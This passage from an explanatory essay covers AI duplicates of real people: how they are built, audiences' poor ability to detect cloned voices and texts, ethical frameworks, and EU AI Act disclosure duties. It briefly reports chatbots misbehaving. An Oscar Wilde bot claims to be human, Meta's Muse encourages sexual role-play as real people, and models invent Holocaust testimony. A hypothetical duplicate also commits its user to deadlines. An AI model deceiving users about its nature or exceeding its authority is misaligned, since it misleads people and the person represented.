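# Reducing the harms of AI duplicates of real people: labels, provenance, verified sources and control over deployment

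## What a digital duplicate is and whom it can harm

A digital duplicate is a partial, at least semi-autonomous AI recreation of a particular real person, in text, voice, video or a mix. The represented person may be living or dead. Social media stars have released chatbot versions of themselves for their followers, and researchers have built a duplicate of a philosopher to see whether his readers could tell the two apart. Companies also sell griefbots, which are duplicates of the dead made for people mourning them. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* described in July 2026 how startups build griefbots from emails, photos and voice recordings.

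A digital duplicate is partial because it recreates only some attributes of a person, such as a way of writing, a voice, a face or a set of opinions. It is semi-autonomous because it produces sentences that nobody wrote or approved beforehand. This distinguishes it from a deepfake clip, in which a cloned voice or face delivers a fixed script. The family of Stacey Wales made such a clip for a court, an AI-generated impact statement depicting her late brother. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports the case alongside chatbots that simulate the dead. Unlike the clip, these chatbots answer questions their makers never foresaw.

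A general chatbot is trained on the writing of very many people but does not represent any of them. It becomes a duplicate when a user asks it to play a named living person, but only for as long as the conversation lasts. An invented AI performer, such as a pop star with a made-up name and face, is not a duplicate because it has no original, even if the singers in its training data object to it.

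The statistical "twin" used in survey research is closer to a digital duplicate. Researchers give a language model one person's answers to several hundred questions and have it predict that person's answers to other questions. The predictions go into a data set, and nobody presents the twin to an audience as the person. Such twins may also be inaccurate. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 19 studies in which the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the real people.

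Legislators sometimes define digital duplicates much more broadly. The British MP Chi Onwurah announced a bill for September 2026 to ban the creation of digital twins without the person's explicit consent. Onwurah's provisional definition in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* covers deepfakes and personal likeness, and the bill is also aimed at the behavioural profiles that platforms use to target advertising. There may be good reasons to regulate those profiles, but labels and watermarks would not help, because an advertising profile is never used to speak to anyone in a person's name.

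### How one is built

Most duplicates are built on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. The easiest way to turn one into a duplicate is prompting, in which the builder writes instructions telling the model whom to imitate and adds a biography or some text samples. For a famous author, the name alone may be enough because the model was trained on the author's work. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, points out that samples supplied when the model is used also let it imitate people who are absent from its training data.

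Retrieval adds a memory by letting the model draw on an archive of the person's messages or writings. Software cuts the archive into short passages and stores each as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When someone asks a question, the software finds the nearest passages and gives them to the model to answer from. The system in *Who are you?* imitated the paper's lead author, Wellyanto, using an archive of 434,085 messages from ten years of chats. For each reply, it fetched the 50 closest passages and put them into a prompt with his 2,400-word autobiography, the results of a personality test and a description of his writing habits. The team did not train a model, and each call to the one they used cost about four cents.

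Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder trains it further on examples, typically part of a conversation paired with the reply the person gave, until its replies sound more like the person's. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) did this to a small open model for less than $5 of computing. With only 500 examples, it could outdo much larger models that worked from prompts.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several duplicates of one volunteer from a decade of private messages. They found that fine-tuning mainly reproduced the style of everyday chat, while retrieval did more to reproduce opinions and preferences. Combining them worked best. One of their examples shows that style and substance are only loosely linked. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction in the volunteer's brisk manner,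 while the version with retrieval alone named action and fantasy.

Software can copy a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. In one common design, one network compresses the recording into a numerical profile of the speaker, and a second reads any text aloud in a voice that fits the profile. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work up to commercial tools that anyone can use. To copy a face, an image-to-video model takes a still picture and generates video frames in which the face moves and talks.

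In a full audiovisual duplicate, the language model composes an answer, then the cloned voice speaks it and the face moves to match. Only the language model affects what the duplicate says. A better voice or face makes the answer more convincing without changing its accuracy.

### Who bears the harm

Bukingolts separates three roles: the operator, who runs the system and passes on its output; the target, whom it imitates; and the audience. One person can fill more than one role. For example, an academic who builds a duplicate of herself to answer students is both operator and target. She has consented to the imitation, but a student may still be misled into thinking she wrote the reply herself. It therefore helps to sort the harms by who suffers them.

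The person a duplicate represents can lose control over what others see them say and do. In *No One Is Like This*, Cole (2026) reported in November that Meta's chatbot Muse sexts while role-playing as real people. A woman named Vanniall tested whether Muse would stop a boundary-pushing fan scenario and found that it encouraged such behaviour. These conversations can stay private, so the person imitated may never learn of them.

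Users may form false beliefs about the person duplicated or about what they are talking to. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes an exchange from 7 November 2026 in which an Oscar Wilde chatbot on Character.ai, a platform for talking to AI characters, was asked whether it was human and replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Few people will conclude that Wilde is alive, and the reply can be read as part of the performance. The same reply would be much harder to excuse from a duplicate of a living doctor or of the user's mother.

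A duplicate can also affect people who never interact with it. Wellyanto sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive. The rest came from the people he wrote to, and the archive involves 2,949 of them. These friends, colleagues and former partners had not explicitly consented to this use of their words. His team removed names, filtered out sensitive conversations and destroyed the processed data afterwards. If a builder took less care, the duplicate might repeat a friend's confidences to a stranger.

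A duplicate can also harm its deployer, the person or institution that puts it before an audience. The clearest example involves a scripted clip. In January 2024 the political consultant Steven Kramer sent Democratic voters in New Hampshire a phone call in which President Biden's cloned voice told them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the audio cost $150 to commission. Kramer received a $6 million fine and criminal charges, and the telephone company that transmitted the calls received a $1 million fine. Kramer meant to deceive, but a museum that means no harm with its duplicate of a local painter may also have to answer for what the duplicate tells visitors, even though no member of staff will have read those sentences first.

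These harms fall unevenly. Sharma and colleagues drew on 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 direct reports and 2,221 Reddit discussions to list 82 distinct risks of synthetic voices. They argue that voice actors and minor internet personalities may be more vulnerable than film stars, because their recordings are just as easy to find and they have less access to lawyers and platforms. Ordinary people can be targets too. In one incident from the study, a high school athletic director cloned a principal's voice and used it to generate racist remarks.

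### Why audiences cannot do the sorting themselves

If people could recognise duplicates when they met them, much of this would matter less. The listening experiments are discouraging.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial tool, using two short recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without warning them about AI, and asked whether both voices were the same person. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said they were the same person about 80% of the time. A second group of 300 listeners knew that some voices were artificial and had to say which. This group correctly identified 60.8% of the clones but mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes.

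The second error rate does more damage in practice because most voices people hear are genuine. If 10 in every 1,000 voicemails were clones, a listener with these error rates would flag about 6 of the clones and about 320 of the genuine messages. Fewer than 2% of the flagged messages would be clones.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found signs that people increasingly mistake real speech for fake. The 1,768 players of their online game judged 71.2% of fake clips correctly, close to the 72.9% in a similar study in 2021, but accuracy on real clips had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. They interpret this as growing distrust of real speech. Some of the fall may be due to different recordings, since the later study took at least some of its real speech from collections that did not exist in 2021. Fakes made with commercial systems were the hardest to detect, and players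 judged 61.3% of them correctly.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners leaned towards calling voice clones human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance. These listeners relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, all of which current systems can reproduce.

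People who know a speaker can also be fooled by a clone of that speaker's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that accuracy was between 60% and 80% in many earlier experiments, but cites one in which participants who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice in only 37% of cases.

The evidence on training is mixed. The accuracy of Müller and Choong's players rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, but they were shown the right answer after every guess, which fraudsters don't do. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, short training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not improve their ability to identify it.

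With text, the question becomes whether it sounds like something the person would write. The best-known test used DigiDan, a duplicate of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made with his consent. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3, now several generations old, on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, kept four machine answers to each without picking the best, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

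The 25 experts on Dennett's work correctly identified his answers to 5.08 of the 10 questions on average, or 51%. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%. Ordinary participants, who saw five questions, got an average of 1.20 right, where guessing would give 1. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own.

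DigiDan's readers could not ask it questions, but Shi and colleagues had people chat for three minutes with either an acquaintance or an imitation of one. The best fine-tuned imitation passed for the real person in 44% of chats and the best prompted one in 25%, while the real people passed in only 71%. In a study by Guo and colleagues, seven friends of a volunteer picked the volunteer's genuine replies most often, while five strangers preferred some of the machine's. The study was small, with only one volunteer, but the pattern is awkward for public figures, whose audiences are almost entirely strangers.

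The Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues published in November 2026, is a harder test for an AI to pass. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, the real person and an impersonator, and must say which is which. The interrogators were 20 friends and colleagues of Wellyanto, and none of them knew that an AI was taking part.

Interrogators picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten further rounds, the system competed against one of the author's friends, who was also imitating him, and the interrogator chose the system in 7. Neither rate differs significantly from chance at this sample size (p = 0.26 and p = 0.34). The 13 out of 20 is compatible with friends being unable to tell the imitation from the author, but also with their being able to identify him four times in five. The author was also running two chats at once in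 those rounds, which probably made it harder for him to sound like himself. Even in a version of the game with only humans, 17 of 30 guesses were correct, which does not differ significantly from chance either.

The interrogators' observations are perhaps more useful than the score. They noticed that the system exaggerated the man it was imitating, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting three times. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it. Developers can correct faults like these, so they are an unreliable way to detect a duplicate.

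### Four questions

Audiences therefore need help from outside the conversation, and a measure can supply it by answering one of four questions.

*Is it a machine?* Disclosure answers this: telling the audience, by a label or a spoken notice, that the speaker or recording is synthetic.

Provenance records and watermarks can help show where a file came from. A provenance record is signed data, attached to the file, that can show how, when and with what tool somebody made or changed it. A watermark, a signal hidden in the sound, picture or wording, can let software recognise the output of a particular generator.

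A digital duplicate is faithful to the extent that its answers match the person's own. A deployer can restrict the duplicate to verified sources and test how it uses them. Verified sources are materials confirmed to come from the person and approved for the purpose.

Whether a duplicate was allowed depends on permission from the person it represents, or from someone entitled to act for them, and on control over who may make and run it. Philosophers have proposed informed consent as one of the conditions for an ethically acceptable duplicate.

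Each of these questions has to be answered separately. Dennett had agreed to DigiDan, and the participants knew that four of every five answers came from a machine, yet experts on his work sometimes mistook its answers for his. If someone had copied one of those answers into an email, nothing in the text would have shown that a machine wrote it. If the New Hampshire call had opened with a notice that the voice was synthetic, voters would have known that they were listening to a machine, but President Biden still would not have given his permission.

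## The ethical conditions for making a duplicate

Dennett's consent was not the only thing in DigiDan's favour. The researchers were also open about the machine's part in the experiment, and nobody needed Dennett himself to be there. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have turned considerations like these into a general test, the minimally viable permissibility principle. Danaher gives its wording in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a post on his blog. Making and using a duplicate is permissible, in any context, if five conditions hold:

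- The represented person gives informed consent to the creation and ongoing use of the duplicate.
- The duplicate brings at least some minimal positive value.
- Third parties who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks and harms.
- There is no reason to think that the situation calls for the person's real, authentic presence.

"Minimally viable" is a phrase from product development. Danaher and Nyholm wanted a principle that most people could accept in most situations, whatever their deeper moral commitments.

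Under the principle, a duplicate that meets all five conditions is permissible, but one that fails a condition is not necessarily wrong. For example, a historian who builds a duplicate of John Stuart Mill cannot get his consent, and so needs a justification other than the principle. Danaher and Nyholm suggest one. They think people keep an interest in how others use their likeness after death, but that this interest probably weakens with time, much as copyright usually expires about 70 years after an author dies.

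Danaher and Nyholm think DigiDan met all five conditions, which would make it permissible under their principle but not necessarily a good idea.

The argument is partly a reply to Dennett, who wanted to outlaw "counterfeit people" of every kind. If the principle is sound and some duplicates satisfy it, a total ban would forbid permissible things. Critics can respond by describing a duplicate that meets all five conditions but is still wrong, which would show that the conditions are too weak. They can also argue that real duplicates hardly ever meet the conditions, in which case the principle may be true but permits almost nothing.

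Danaher and Nyholm also allow a looser reading, on which a duplicate is more clearly permissible the more fully it meets the conditions. This goes beyond their original claim that the conditions are sufficient, because failing to meet a sufficient condition is not in itself a reason against a duplicate. It is a reason only if consent, transparency and the other conditions matter in their own right. Most people probably believe they do, which may be why people so easily treat the five conditions as a checklist.

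### Consent and transparency

One objection to the consent condition is that it intrudes on private life. Critics argue that if someone is free to throw darts at a picture of her boss in her bedroom, she shouldn't need his permission to build a duplicate to shout at. Danaher and Nyholm reply that such a duplicate might not stay private, and that building it takes more personal data than a picture does.

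Young (2026), in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, proposes a presumptive right not to be simulated, which would apply even if the duplicate never left its maker's computer. In the *Star Trek* episode of the title, an engineer spends his free time with simulated versions of his colleagues, one of them sexualised. Young argues that this gives him something that watching or profiling them would not: a stand-in he can question, befriend or insult while the real colleague has no say. Because the right is presumptive, whoever builds a duplicate must justify it, but not every simulation is forbidden.

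A more serious objection is that nobody can give valid consent to being duplicated, because a language model's answers are unpredictable and the person cannot know exactly what she is agreeing to. In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) even ask whether duplication might resemble slavery, in that a person cannot truly consent to it. That seems too strong. People authorise lawyers and spokespeople without knowing exactly what they will say, and this is acceptable because the authority has limits and the person who gave it can withdraw it.

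Outsiders will often struggle to confirm that a duplicate has such limits. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed the public documents of 93 services, most of them for recreating or commemorating the dead. For 82 of the services, they found little information about consent or authority. Some of these services may have procedures that their public documents don't describe.

For duplicates of the dead, *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) sets a stricter standard. The duplicate should be based on what the person intended before death, and "every party implicated" should give permission. If those parties include everyone whose messages are used to make the duplicate, hardly any builder could comply.

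People can be harmed by a duplicate they fully understand, which is a problem for the transparency condition. A mourner may know that a machine generates her father's replies and, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, return to them anyway because they occupy his place in her life. This limits what we should expect from transparency, but it is hardly a reason to drop the condition.

The wording also has a gap, because it covers only third parties and not the person duplicated. A person with dementia might talk to a duplicate of herself without understanding what it is. Danaher and Nyholm would not allow the duplicate in that case.

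### How much value is enough?

The value condition excludes very little. It would allow someone to make a duplicate of themselves for amusement when they are alone in the evening. Danaher and Nyholm want to rule out only gratuitous or harmful uses, such as tormenting someone. They also require that other people can endorse the value, so a fraudster's profits would not count.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that this is enough, because even a duplicate that looks harmless depends on AI systems that use energy and on workers who prepare data, some of them in poor conditions. A joke that someone enjoys for five minutes has some value, but perhaps not enough to justify its share of these harms.

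Danaher and Nyholm require that a duplicate do some good and that someone has appropriately reduced the harm it can be expected to cause. A critic who cares about proportion requires that the good exceed the harm still expected once the safeguards are in place. A duplicate can therefore pass the first test but fail the second if it does some good but less than the remaining expected harm.

Danaher and Nyholm can reply that they intend the value and mitigation conditions to work together so that the benefits outweigh the harms. Mitigation would then count as appropriate only if it brought the remaining risk, R, below the duplicate's value, V. This answers the objection, but the value required is then no longer minimal, because it rises with the remaining risk.

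Other critics think duplication can destroy value. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* reports an argument by Miyahara and Shimizu that rare talents lose value when somebody clones them. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine a chatbot version of a person on millions of computers, good enough to fool close friends, and ask whether that person has become less scarce and therefore less valuable. The answer surely depends on the kind of value. A lecturer's fee could fall if anyone can consult her duplicate for free, but her daughter has no reason to value her less. The lecturer's loss of income, if she chose it, is also easier to accept than the loss her duplicate causes a rival lecturer who never consented.

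*Non-death loss and GenAI* proposes a much higher standard for duplicates that imitate a living person as they were before an illness. Such a duplicate should demonstrably contribute to the wellbeing of both the person it represents and the carer who talks to it. The stricter standard makes sense here because the carer could come to prefer the duplicate to the real person. Applying it to every duplicate would rule out using one alone for an evening's amusement, because nobody is going to run a trial to demonstrate the benefit.

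### How much mitigation is appropriate?

Danaher and Nyholm leave "appropriate" vague on purpose. Nobody can remove every risk, and some are far more concrete than others. Identity theft is an obvious danger, but it is hard to say how anyone would guard against a gradual decline in the value of individuality. They suggest a risk matrix, a grid that ranks each harm by its likelihood and severity. The burden should normally fall on whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects, though an employer who profits from the duplicate may be a better choice.

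A matrix shows which risks to tackle first, but not when to stop. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposes scaling the safeguards to how much authority a duplicate has to act for the person and how far it acts without instructions. In the paper's hypothetical case, a designer called Maya has a duplicate that drafts her emails and eventually attends minor meetings for her, where it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. The paper argues that the duplicate should need separate authorisation before it moves from drafting emails to accepting contractual commitments.

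This works well for an office but less well for a griefbot, which doesn't sign anything but may still do harm by what it says. Bonagiri and colleagues see a similar difficulty in their other case, in which a clinic tests possible treatments on a model of a patient. The model has little direct authority, but it can have a lot of influence because clinicians act on its predictions.

In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher writes that the risks are significant and that "it is hard to mitigate them appropriately". He and Nyholm suspect that mitigating them is the hardest of the five conditions to meet, mainly because a digital duplicate is so easy to copy. The authorities could lock up a biological copy of a person, but a digital one can spread as pirated music did. Danaher and Nyholm say they are not qualified to judge whether security measures or a kill switch could reduce the danger enough.

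This doubt weakens their reply to Dennett. If makers lose control of most duplicates after releasing them, the principle may permit only a few, such as research systems that never leave the laboratory. It would then be close to a ban with an exemption for research.

### When only the person will do

During the 2024 Olympics, Google showed an advertisement, "Dear Sydney", in which a father asks its Gemini chatbot to help his daughter write a fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Google withdrew it after a backlash. Kozlovski and Makhortykh use the case to explain the presence condition, since people objected that a fan letter is supposed to be personal, however clumsy the wording. No duplicate was involved, because Gemini was not imitating the girl, but the example shows why presence differs from transparency. Disclosing Gemini's help would have been honest but would not have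 made the letter any more her own.

An apology is a stronger case. Suppose a manager insults a colleague and sends his duplicate to apologise. The duplicate discloses that it is a duplicate and uses exactly the words he would have used. The colleague is not deceived, but the manager has not taken responsibility for anything and may not know what the duplicate said. If he had first read the words and signed them, the result would be more like a dictated letter, which only some people would accept as an apology.

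Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a husband who sends a duplicate to chat with his wife each evening because he is busy. She could tell the duplicate about her day, but the point of the chats was for her husband to listen.

One objection is that such expectations are only conventions. Paying someone to mourn at a parent's funeral looks disrespectful in some cultures, but in ancient Rome and modern Taiwan professional mourners have been a sign of respect. Danaher and Nyholm accept that the list of occasions will change and that people will disagree about it. For example, a student may want her real teacher when the teacher thinks a duplicate is good enough.

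They nevertheless call this the easiest condition to meet, since it only requires people to refrain from using duplicates on certain occasions. That is true once everyone knows which occasions those are, but the condition's wording makes them harder to identify, because it asks that there be "no reason" to think that real presence is required. If the student's wish counts as a reason, the condition fails in almost every case where people disagree. If only good reasons count, someone has to decide whether hers is a good one.

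### Duplicates of Holocaust survivors

The Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony project already lets museum visitors put questions to recorded survivors. Software matches each question to the closest answer the survivor gave on video. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider a successor built on generative AI, which would rephrase the testimony and answer questions the survivor was never asked, using a cloned voice and generated video. They then apply the five conditions to this successor.

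Kozlovski and Makhortykh begin with presence. On one view, only a witness can give testimony, so a duplicate can only simulate it. They see some merit in this view but think the debate is becoming theoretical, because soon no survivors will be left and people will know them only through recordings. But the absence of survivors does not show that a duplicate is an adequate substitute. A recording preserves what a witness said, while a duplicate produces new sentences that no witness ever said. They come close to conceding this point later, when they ask whether AI-enhanced testimony should still count as testimony.

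They think the duplicate would have positive value because it could keep later generations engaged with survivors' stories. It might also help people hear from older survivors such as Primo Levi, who left rich writings but died too early to record the high-quality video that current projects use. They acknowledge that this is speculative, and they consider the minimal threshold too low for such a sensitive subject. If the benefits must outweigh the risks, the duplicate does not yet meet that standard.

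Transparency is easier, at least in its basic form, because museum visitors will generally understand that they are not talking to the survivor. They will find it harder to tell which answers come from the survivor's testimony and which the model has extrapolated.

Consent is one of the two conditions that Kozlovski and Makhortykh find difficult. Many living survivors are elderly and may struggle to grasp what the technology does. Some may be so eager to reach future generations that they pay too little attention to the risks. When a survivor has died, it is unclear whether the archive or the family should decide. Even a survivor who understands the technology well cannot foresee everything her duplicate might say.

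Eva Kor's case shows how a duplicate could misrepresent someone. Josef Mengele's staff experimented on her and her twin sister at Auschwitz, and in 1995 she returned there and publicly forgave the Nazis, which remains controversial among other survivors. She gave an interview for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019. A generative duplicate would misrepresent her if it dwelt on her anger, and would caricature her if it only ever forgave. Someone might also ask it about forgiveness after the Rwandan genocide, and we can't determine her answer from her views on the Nazis. Language models also tend to reproduce the most common views in their training data, so a duplicate could easily lose a view as unusual as hers.

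The other difficult condition is mitigation, because the duplicate can harm several groups at once. It may misrepresent survivors and mislead visitors. Earlier research by Makhortykh and others found that AI models can invent eyewitness accounts of the Holocaust even when nobody asks them to. Museums and developers also risk public anger. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe a duplicate of Heinrich Himmler that expressed regret for his crimes, and one of Anne Frank, made for schools, that avoided blaming the Nazis for her death.

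They propose limits on what the duplicate may answer and supervision by trained staff. But they repeatedly note that these safeguards make the conversation less lifelike, and much of the benefit came from its being lifelike. In the notation above, reducing R also reduces V.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh conclude that the duplicate meets the conditions on presence, value and transparency, but that consent and mitigation need substantial work. They give no final verdict, but they do not want museums to wait until every question is answered, because developing good safeguards requires prototypes to test them on.

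### Weighing harm in context

Nyholm and Kozlovski have since joined 21 other authors in proposing a different approach. It began at a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to a preprint by Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Deepfakes*. The preprint's subtitle included the phrase "an International Ethical Consensus". The version published in July 2026, by Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, uses the more modest "towards an international consensus".

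Hurshman and colleagues treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts rather than as a general-purpose technology. Their two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, with four supporting values: permission to use information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each concern matters can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

Most of these concerns also appear in Danaher and Nyholm's principle, and both approaches would probably allow DigiDan. They differ when a duplicate addresses one concern well and another badly.

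Suppose a well-known doctor agrees to a duplicate that tells jokes to patients in a hospital waiting room. A sign identifies it as a duplicate, filters block most medical questions, and no patient expects to meet the doctor there. Occasionally, though, a patient takes a joke about skipping pills seriously. If the filters count as appropriate mitigation, Danaher and Nyholm's principle permits the duplicate, because a little amusement is enough value. The framework of Hurshman and colleagues would require the amusement to justify a small risk of serious harm in a medical setting, which it probably could not.

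The opposite can happen when a widow builds a griefbot from her husband's messages, for her own use, and he never said whether he would have wanted it. Without his consent, the principle doesn't settle whether the griefbot is acceptable, but anyone who uses the principle as a checklist will reject it. Hurshman and colleagues can treat the missing consent as one consideration among several, and could accept the griefbot if it comforts her and does little harm.

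Because their approach starts from harm, it also gives direct grounds for condemning a duplicate, which the principle, strictly read, does not. If a political consultant released a duplicate of a president to talk voters out of voting, it would fail several of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions, but under the principle that alone would not make it wrong.

Weighing harms and values is less predictable than applying fixed conditions. A museum that meets all five of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions knows in advance that it has a defence, whereas people weighing harms and values may agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. The widow's sister-in-law might think that her brother's silence matters more than the comfort the widow gets from the griefbot, and a list of values without fixed weights cannot settle which of them is right.

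## Telling people that they are dealing with a duplicate

Disclosure for an ordinary chatbot can be as simple as "You are talking to an AI". A duplicate needs a fuller disclosure, because the audience may also want to know whom it imitates and whether that person approved. A museum could label its duplicate of a local painter "AI-generated", "AI-generated imitation of the painter" or "AI-generated imitation, made with the painter's approval". Visitors who see either of the first two labels have to guess whether she approved.

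It is hard for a short label to convey what a person has approved. Daniel Dennett agreed to the making of DigiDan, but that did not commit him to its answers. "Approved by Daniel Dennett" would have correctly described the model, but not any sentence he disagreed with. It would have been more accurate to use a longer notice saying that he had agreed to the model but did not vouch for what it wrote.

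A deployer also has to decide when to give the notice. An announcement at the start misses people who join later. A badge that stays on the screen reaches them, but regular users may stop noticing it. Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect an AI, and most interrogators in the Personal Imitation Game did not.

The choice of channel for a notice matters because each channel can fail. A caption can't be seen during a phone call, and viewers miss a spoken notice if the video is muted. If a user saves a recording and sends it to a friend, the friend won't see a notice that was part of the app's interface.

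If the duplicate itself gives the notice, the disclosure may depend on the same language model that plays the character. This can go wrong, as when the Oscar Wilde chatbot called itself "quite human". A fixed notice from the deployer or the platform doesn't depend on what the model generates.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed disclosure duties are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Four of the duties matter for duplicates:

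| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The AI is obvious |
| Mark synthetic sound, pictures, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter the material |
| Label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the label | Deployer | None for ordinary uses, but a lighter form of label for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
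| Label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Each duty also has an exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

None of these rules makes an exception for consent, so a duplicate made with the person's permission still needs disclosure. The European Commission gives the example of a company that shows its employees a realistic synthetic video of the chief executive congratulating them. The video is a deepfake and needs a label, even though the executive has presumably agreed to it. A labelled duplicate is still unlawful if it breaks other rules, such as those on data protection or the use of someone's likeness.

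The Act defines "provider" broadly. A museum that commissions a duplicate and runs it under its own name is a provider, even if another company wrote the software. So is a company that modifies an existing system with new training data and offers the result under its own name. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on a celebrity's interviews could therefore owe the provider's duties. If the firm also publishes videos of the duplicate, it owes the deployer's duties too.

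The exception for obvious AI is narrow. The Commission limits it to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI, and rules it out for systems open to the public that vulnerable people, such as children, might use. Even if everyone knows that Oscar Wilde is dead, users of a Wilde chatbot may still need to be told that it is AI, because a living person could be writing the replies.

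The Act's labelling rules are weaker for text than for sound or video. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video, so a duplicate that only writes is never one. People who chat with a text duplicate must still be told that it is an AI. But a newspaper that prints the duplicate's answers can leave out the label if an editor has reviewed and fact-checked them and someone takes editorial responsibility. An editor can check a date in an answer by DigiDan, but would find it much harder to check whether Dennett would have given that answer.

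Films and satire have a lighter duty to disclose duplicates. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor must still disclose the replica, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film, such as in the credits. When a work both informs and entertains, the Commission wants it treated as informative. A museum that presented a duplicate of a Holocaust survivor would therefore probably need the ordinary label, however much artistry went into the duplicate.

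The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the deployer's duties, so the duplicates they make need no visible label. The Commission applies this exemption even to individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Someone who clones a neighbour's voice and posts the result as a joke would not have to label it under the Act, though the neighbour might have a claim under other laws. This is a large gap because voice cloning is cheap. The provider of the cloning tool must still add a machine-readable mark, but listeners won't hear it.

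Research is also exempt. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation, which would be pointless if the researchers had to tell them first. If the researchers later offered the same system to the public, they would have to disclose that it is an AI.

The marking duty also depends on whose words a synthetic voice speaks. Realistic speech in a specific person's voice normally needs a mark, but the Commission exempts assistive technology that only transforms what a disabled person wants to say, including customised synthetic voices. If a man who has lost his speech types sentences for a clone of his old voice to read aloud, he is still their author. The exemption would be much harder to justify if a language model composed the sentences for him.

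An unrecorded live conversation with a duplicate may also go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and the users know that they are dealing with AI.

### Grace period, fines and the code of practice

Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The grace period did not cover the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, or the duty to label deepfakes. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes made before August, so unlabelled ones will circulate lawfully for years.

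National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, together with the Commission's AI Office and, for the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

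A voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, sets out practical ways to comply with the duties on marking and labelling. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*, about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the video-avatar company Synthesia among those that signed the part on marking. Signatories to the part on labelling include Getty Images and Lufthansa. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but must show by other means that they meet them.

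The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* comes with a free, optional icon. It consists mainly of the letters "AI", and some versions add "generated" or "modified". On the chief executive's video, the icon would show employees that AI had made it, but not whether the executive had approved the words. The Act does not require the company to add that information.

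### Four hard cases

Suppose a company uses a duplicate of its sales director to run a conference call. The duplicate introduces itself as an AI at the start, and a client joins ten minutes later. The Commission counts each person's first interaction separately, so the opening notice does not cover the client. The software has to detect when someone joins and repeat the notice, or repeat it often enough to reach people who join late.

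Broadcasts raise the same difficulty, because people tune in at any time. The code asks its signatories to repeat a video's label at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions such as advertising breaks. For audio, it asks for repeated spoken notices or tones where appropriate. But a listener who tunes in just after one notice and leaves before the next will miss both. Video broadcasters can avoid this problem by keeping the label on screen throughout, but a continuous spoken notice would make an audio interview unbearable.

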